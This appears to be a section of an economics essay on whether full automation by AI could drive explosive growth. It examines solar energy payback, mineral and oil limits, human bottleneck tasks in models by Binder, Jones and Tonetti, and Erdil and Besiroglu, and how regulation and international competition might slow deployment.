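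Aluminium is a much better solution. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current but weighs half as much, and motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger than copper-wound ones. Copper supply therefore complicates building a very large solar industry but doesn't limit its size.

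### Energy payback

A solar panel must first return the energy that went into making it. The time this takes is its energy payback time, and it limits how fast an energy supply can build more of itself. If the payback time is *P* years, the growth rate *g* can't exceed

*g* = 1/*P*,

so the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.693 × *P*.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the energy payback time of today's silicon panels at about a year. If a solar farm uses all its electricity to make more panels, the original panels therefore produce enough energy in a year to double the farm's average output from, say, one gigawatt to two. The new panels also supply energy for panel-making once they start working, which cuts the doubling time to about eight months. If half the electricity goes to other uses, such as steelmaking, doubling takes 17 months. If three-quarters does, it takes almost three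 years.

Delays lengthen these doubling times. If panels start generating power half a year after the energy goes into making them, the shortest rises from eight months to twelve, according to the lag equation in the previous section.

Input-output tables give a longer payback than a year, because they also count energy in everything else that the power industry buys. Binder estimates 1.6 years for a power industry that consists entirely of solar farms. He calculates the equivalent figure for other industries, such as how long a steel industry takes to make the steel needed to reproduce itself:

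| Industry | Payback time now | Payback time with all energy from solar |
|---|---|---|
| Power generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |

Switching to solar power would make power generation by far the slowest industry, rather than one of several slow ones. Without construction lags or the equipment that exists only for human workers, Binder's economy could grow at 1.15 a year on its present energy sources, doubling every seven months, but only at 0.48 on solar power, doubling every 17 months. Free energy would raise the 1.15 rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

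### Panels that last only a year

Manufacturers build today's solar panels to survive outdoors for 25 years. Most of a panel's weight is there to make it durable, but durability matters little to an industry that doubles every few months. With help from an AI model, Binder designed a solar power system that has to last only one year. Its panel is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and unrolls across the ground like the sheeting farmers lay over crops. Steel staples hold it down. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that capture sunlight in films less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

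The panel alone would take little more than a day to generate the energy used to make it. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines raises this to about ten days. After also allowing for the energy needed to build the factories that make all this, and for construction lags, Binder gets a shortest doubling time of 16 days. Slow transport between factories could lengthen it to about a month.

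At 16 days per doubling, panels would cover all of Earth's land in less than five months. Before then, known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 TW, and those of tin at about 1,000 TW. Iodine is available from seawater, and Binder expects that engineers could design cells without caesium. He says copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land. That is consistent with his own table only if miners find a lot more copper, since covering all land takes 5.3 billion tons and the table lists resources of 1.5 billion.

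Nobody has built this system. Its batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, not a year. The weight of the factories is an AI model's estimate. The design also makes every layer as thin as possible, although exploratory engineering calls for caution. The design is useful mainly as evidence that the one-year energy payback time of today's panels results from how people build them, and that a much shorter time is physically possible.

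### Metals

Minerals become harder to extract as miners use up the best deposits. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly another 800 million tons. The average ore contained 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder expects the next ore to be mined to contain 0.37% copper once the economy has doubled and 0.15% once it has grown tenfold. When the concentration halves, a mine must dig and crush twice as much rock for each ton of metal, which takes about twice as much equipment.

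*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more mining equipment each ton of metal would need as the economy grew:

| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Dysprosium, used in strong magnets | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

Poorer ores slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy and most of what a growing industry needs is steel. Binder estimates that they lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 over the first few doublings, which adds about a week to the doubling time. He considers this an overestimate, because manufacturers would switch to cheaper materials.

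The copper figure for a tenfold economy is less certain than the others. If each machine used as much copper as it does today, such an economy would need another 7.2 billion tons, more than geologists think remains in deposits worth mining. Binder acknowledges that his extrapolation probably doesn't hold for copper. Either aluminium would replace much of it, or miners would turn to new sources such as the metal-rich nodules on the deep-sea floor.

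A reader of the series calculated that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as mines now produce would cost more than the entire economy. He accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but pointed out that electronics needs gold. Binder's estimates only partly address this. They group gold and silver with iron, and making that whole group 20 times as equipment-intensive lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.64, but gold from common rock would cost far more than 20 times as much.

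Electronics uses about 300 tons of gold a year, less than a tenth of the gold sold. People already hold more than 200,000 tons, mostly as jewellery and bars. That stock would supply electronics for centuries at the present rate, but for only about seven years if electronics production grew a hundredfold and each product used as much gold as now. Chipmakers have already replaced much of their gold wire with copper.

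Binder's method treats scarcity as a cost, so it leaves out the time it takes to open a mine. To double the copper in use within four years, mines would have to produce 200 million tons a year, almost nine times what they produce now. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it is hard to find a valuable mineral that people have exhausted, because extraction has improved as demand has grown. This is encouraging, but past demand grew by only a few per cent a year, which gave miners decades to adapt.

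### Oil and electrification

Oil would run short much sooner than any major metal. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that about 500 billion went into building the equipment, roads and buildings that now exist, while people burned the rest in daily use. Quadrupling the economy would mean building three more of the same size, which would take another 1,500 billion barrels. That would use up nearly all the remaining oil, even if none went to driving or flying.

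The reader who asked about gold had earlier objected that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas, and that construction relies less on oil than on other fuels. Binder answered that he was describing today's production methods, and that there are plenty of substitutes. The oil estimate is best read as a reason to expect a change of fuel, because it doesn't show that growth would stop.

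Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer. The climate would limit the use of both before supplies ran out. Fossil fuels now release about 37 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. After five doublings of the economy, one year's emissions would exceed half of all fossil fuel emissions to date.

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar farms and nuclear plants take more equipment to build for the energy they supply. Binder calculated the effect by imagining that a single technology supplied the whole grid. These doubling times leave out construction lags and assume that the economy reinvests all its output:

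| Energy supply | Doubling time at 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 14 months | 12 months |
| Wind | 15 months | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 17 months | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 22 months | 18 months |

An economy running on fossil fuels would double in 10 to 11 months, or in 14 months if extracting oil and gas came to require five times as much equipment. Binder concludes that, at today's costs, a fully electric economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

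The reader who raised gold and oil also objected that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough for a reliable supply from solar panels. Binder agreed and said that batteries can be expensive. Batteries that hold four hours of a solar farm's peak output store most of a day's production, which would last through a night but not a cloudy week, while batteries that hold four hours of its average output would run out before midnight. If eight hours of storage cost twice as much as four, the doubling time at 2023 costs would rise from 22 months to about two and a half years. In that case, nuclear plants or a mixture of sources would allow faster growth than solar power alone.

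Binder's other reply was the one-year solar system, whose batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. The ore costs almost nothing, but the batteries return only about 55% of the electricity put into them.

### What holds up electricity supply now

Shortages of equipment and workers, along with slow permitting, are holding back power plant construction today. Fortune (2025) reported that manufacturers had sold out of gas turbines for the next few years and that new nuclear power was almost a decade away. It expected solar, wind and batteries to provide most new capacity for the rest of the decade, whatever they cost.

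Full automation would relieve part of the turbine shortage. Robots could staff new turbine factories and cast the heat-resistant blades, though the factories would still take time to build. But manufacturers also hesitate to expand because an earlier boom collapsed, and robots would not ease their worries about future orders. The shortage of large transformers, which change the voltage between power plants and customers, is more clearly due to a lack of labour. Skilled workers wind much of each transformer by hand, and buyers often wait years.

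*The Rise of AI*, a report by the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, says that the United States has the technical capacity to expand its gas supply and power plants, and that the main obstacles are "institutional and regulatory". It also says that the pace of demand from AI is straining supply chains and the workforce. If the report ranks these obstacles correctly, full automation would remove the strain on supply chains and the workforce but leave the larger institutional and regulatory obstacles in place.

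Connecting a plant to the grid requires both technical work and decisions by people. An American grid operator must study how each new plant would affect the network, and applicants can wait for years. AI could do the calculations much faster, and robots could string the cables, but neither could give a landowner's consent to a power line across her fields or decide who pays for it. Some companies avoid the queue by building generators on their own sites, and an automated factory could do the same.

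MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to overcome slow permitting, because a country that waived permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. That is plausible for a country with land, minerals and a government able to override local objections. Even in such a country, power equipment would take time to build. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything it could without lowering living standards.

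## What if some tasks still need people?

Binder's growth rates, like Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, are based on the assumption that machines perform every task in production. If machines did 95% of the work and people had to do the rest, how much of that growth remained would depend on how essential the remaining tasks were to production and how many people could move into them.

### Complements and bottlenecks

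Two tasks are complements if more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A builder with twice as many bricks but no extra mortar can't build twice as much wall. If machines can do only one of two complementary tasks, the other becomes a bottleneck task, and output depends on how much of it people get done.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one task with another. When one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. If σ is 0, production needs the tasks in fixed proportions. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of the other.

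The constant-elasticity production function treats σ as the same at every scale. Let *H* be the work that people do and *M* the work that machines do, both set to 1 today, and let *w* be the weight of the human tasks. Output *Y* then satisfies

*Y*ʳ = *wH*ʳ + (1 − *w*)*M*ʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is one-half, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes

1/*Y* = *w*/*H* + (1 − *w*)/*M*.

If human tasks have a weight of 5%, multiplying machine work by 10 gives 1/*Y* = 0.05 + 0.095, so output rises 6.9-fold. Multiplying it by 1,000 raises output 19.6-fold. The human term stays at 0.05 however large *M* becomes, so output can never exceed 20 times its starting level.

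This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. It falls to 3.6 times if σ is 0.3 and rises to about 1,100 times if σ is 0.7. Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do 95% of today's human work, so any value of σ for such an economy is an extrapolation.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and try to estimate how much these tasks have held back growth. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as a person. The firm gains nothing at the moment of the switch, because the two cost the same, but it gains afterwards because machines improve faster than people do.

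To apply the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade. Official statistics don't record this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for estimates. For the car industry, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that workers already did in 1950, such as installing windshields. In another prompt, they asked how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals. They averaged the answers, counting every task equally. For American private business as a whole, they put the automated share at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

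Combining these shares with official data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. (Productivity here means output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain.)

The AI estimates are weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results in their January 2026 draft. Their prompt for the car industry includes an instruction to take into account "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, evidently left over from the prompt for agriculture. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

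The headline result has also changed. The January draft attributed 134% of productivity growth to automation. The March draft's figure is lower, at 87%, because Jones and Tonetti cut σ from 0.5 to 0.3. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, gives "around half" of economic growth, which is a broader measure.

Jones and Tonetti have some evidence that σ is low. Published estimates of how easily equipment replaces labour overall centre on about 0.5. They argue that σ, which measures substitution between individual tasks, should be no higher, because the overall figure includes the firm's option to automate more tasks. They also point out that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. That is what one would expect if cheap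 computing can't replace other tasks, but it is weaker evidence about machines that keep learning to do those tasks.

### What their simulations imply

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving at the pace seen in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, though limits on energy and materials would stop growth in a real economy before then.

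Jones and Tonetti run each future three ways, with full automation at some date, with 3% of tasks never automated, and with a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower future, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, full automation produces explosive growth, while permanent human tasks eventually hold growth to about the rate at which people get better at them, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

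Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that full automation would lead to explosive growth, but they disagree with Binder about how long the economy will stay just short of full automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that the large gains are delayed because faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that weak links may bring some dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can cause great harm.

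Critics think the model takes too little account of recent AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This objection is strong because the last human tasks would be the most expensive ones and the most profitable to automate. Coey also notes that the model leaves out self-improving AI and digital workers. The lack of digital workers seems less important, because an AI that can do a task already counts as a machine in this model, and one that can't doesn't remove the bottleneck, however many copies exist.

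In the July 2026 blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario at the time. The blogger's main reason is that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. If timing is their main disagreement, the dispute is largely about AI and robotics, and economic history can't settle it.

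### Cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did when it was written. Factories meanwhile produce far more per worker and pay higher wages, so orchestras must also pay more to keep their players. Concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, even though musicians are no less efficient than before. Economists call this cost disease, and it affects any service that still needs about as much human time as it used to.

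The production function above shows how far it could go. These figures again assume that σ is one-half and that human tasks have a weight of 5%:

| Machine work | Total output | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% |

Statisticians weight each product by what buyers spend on it when they calculate the growth of gross domestic product (GDP). By the bottom row, machine-made goods are so cheap that doubling their quantity again would raise total output by only about 1%.

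If the human tasks are nursing and teaching, physical production in the bottom row has grown a thousandfold and the ceiling of 20 applies only to GDP, but if they are part of making steel, the ceiling applies to steel output too. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably keep for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring and perhaps the deal have much to do with industry, and the builders of a new factory can design its wiring for robots.

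Binder accepts that human services will become expensive, but he forecasts physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP. He considers physical output the better guide because military power, employment and material abundance all depend on how much gets built. This answers objections based on care work or concerts, but not an objection about a task that factories still need people to do.

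### Moving people into the remaining tasks

Binder replies that the people whom machines replace elsewhere can do those tasks. Suppose a plant employs 100 people, and machines take over 95% of their tasks. If all tasks take equal time, five people can do what is left, and the other 95 can staff 19 more plants. Production can therefore grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. Binder expects that engineers will probably have worked out how to automate the final tasks by then.

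This twentyfold expansion has a different origin from the ceiling calculated earlier. The earlier figure assumed that people stay in their present tasks and that machine work can partly substitute for theirs. Binder's figure requires no substitution at all, but everyone has to move. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a formula that allows both. If people must still do a fraction *f* of the tasks, unlimited machine work raises output by a factor of

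(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

For *f* = 5%, moving people multiplies every ceiling by 20:

| σ | Ceiling if people stay put | Ceiling if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No growth | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.7 | About 1,100 times | About 22,000 times |

Whether workers can move therefore matters as much as σ. Jones and Tonetti let workers move in their long-run simulations but not in their simpler calculations. In one of those calculations, they assume that machines provide unlimited amounts of all the cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. The gain would be larger if many office workers then took physical jobs.

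Binder's reply holds if "one task in 20" means a twentieth of the work that people do now. But it could also mean a twentieth of all tasks, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that people performed only 19% of those in 2023. In that case, machines would take over only about three-quarters of people's present work, and the freed workers would allow a little less than a fourfold expansion.

People also have to learn the remaining tasks quickly enough. If industry doubles every year, expanding twentyfold in a little over four years, the number of people doing those tasks must also double every year. That is feasible for trolley loaders but much harder for electricians or commissioning engineers, who need years of practice. If training could increase a specialist workforce by only 20% a year, and production needed those specialists in fixed proportion, industry would also grow by only 20% a year and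 take nearly four years to double, however capable the robots were. AI instruction might speed up the training, and workers from shops and offices would enlarge the pool of recruits, but beginners would still need time to gain an expert's experience.

Finally, the human work per unit of output may change as industry grows. Binder's calculation assumes it stays constant, so each doubling of industry requires exactly twice as much human work. If each doubling instead requires 2.5 times as much, because sites become more crowded and disputes multiply, the reserve of workers runs out after slightly less than a tenfold expansion. If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as much, because identical factories raise the same problems, the reserve allows more than a 160-fold expansion. An automated industry could keep the increase below twofold per doubling by building many copies of a few designs.

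If human and machine work are needed in fixed proportions, each halving of the human share allows one more doubling. A share of 5% allows 4.3 doublings, and a share of 0.1% allows ten. Ten doublings could transform life on Earth, but Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm has to double about 55 times from its first square kilometre. No realistic reserve of workers would be enough, so the last human tasks in mining and manufacturing would have to be automated before the swarm was complete.

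### How Erdil and Besiroglu weigh the objections

Bottlenecks are only one reason to doubt that automation would bring very fast growth. Davidson (2021) reviewed many others in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He concluded that explosive growth, which he defined as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, was plausible by 2100 but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, though they weren't asked to consider advanced AI.

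Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch, assessed nine objections using roughly the same definition. They judged how likely each one was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all of the work people do:

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads slowly | 10–33% |
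| People can't make AI do reliably what they want | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that even a 10,000-fold rise in output would not count as explosive if it took 80 years, since that is about 12% a year. But they consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible transition. They also argue that automation at a steady pace would produce most of its growth near the end. With σ at one-half and workers free to move, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by at most 11%, while raising the automated share from 90% to 95% can quadruple it.

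Erdil and Besiroglu treat a preference for human work as a bottleneck too. Even if people insisted on human labour for a quarter of all tasks and σ were one-third, output could rise eightfold. They say this would be explosive if it happened in less than a decade, but growth of 30% a year requires it within eight years. They regard 5–10% of tasks and a σ of 0.7 as more realistic, which would allow output to grow a thousandfold or more. That σ is more than twice Jones and Tonetti's later figure, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between the two pairs.

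Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century. Individually weak objections can still add up. If each of the five stronger ones had a 20% chance of blocking growth, each of the other four had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none blocked it would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds higher because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. For example, very capable AI would help to overcome several obstacles, and a high σ would weaken every objection about bottlenecks. That is reasonable, but their verdict then depends on how closely the objections are connected, which they don't estimate.

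Other economists expect far less, at least in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate 0.7. Binder objects that forecasts like Acemoglu's essentially assume AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities. They don't estimate what would happen if machines could do nearly everything. The optimistic literature is also limited, because much of it has the same backer. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's report and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's, and Binder works for the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving.

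### Limits that people choose

Rules that require a person's approval create bottleneck tasks even where machines could do the work. If every new factory needs its own approval from a licensed inspector, doubling construction requires twice as many inspectors.

Inspection also takes time. In the one-industry model used earlier, adding six months of safety checks to a three-month construction lag would lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to between 15 and 16. Such checks slow growth without stopping it, and the delay may be worthwhile if they prevent a fault from being copied into thousands of factories.

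Governments could instead restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest limits on the largest training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in places such as hospitals and courts, and strict enforcement of intellectual property in training data. Governments could find large training runs because they need so much hardware, but developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computing. Estimates of the time needed to halve the computing required range from 9 to 16 months, so enforcing a limit that affects only a few large companies today would eventually require surveillance of many small ones.

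Companies might also refuse to hand over full control if they could not trust the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that this has the same effect as a technical limit, because a person would have to supervise or decide. A factory owner who fears an expensive accident has a reason to keep supervisors even if no treaty requires them.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but thinks competition would make it impractical to refuse the technology outright. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. When industry doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots, and the temptation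 to use them would persist.

Erdil and Besiroglu support this view with England's attempt to keep its industrial technology from other countries. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The example shows how hard it is to deny a valuable technology to others who want it, but it is weaker evidence about countries that choose not to use a technology. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while neighbouring France kept its own running. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because it offers far greater wealth and a military advantage. Arms control has been imperfect, as they say, but it has had some effect.

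Governments have already shown they will interfere with valuable AI. Binder mentions that the United States imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, days after its release. The controls didn't last, and they restricted foreigners' access, as a theory of national rivalry would predict.

Binder's claim that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" is the most doubtful part of his argument. A country that defied an agreement would still depend on suppliers around the world. The few countries that make the most advanced chips and lithography machines could refuse to sell to it. Their refusal would restrain a small country much more than China or the United States, and it would work only until the defiant country could make the missing equipment itself.
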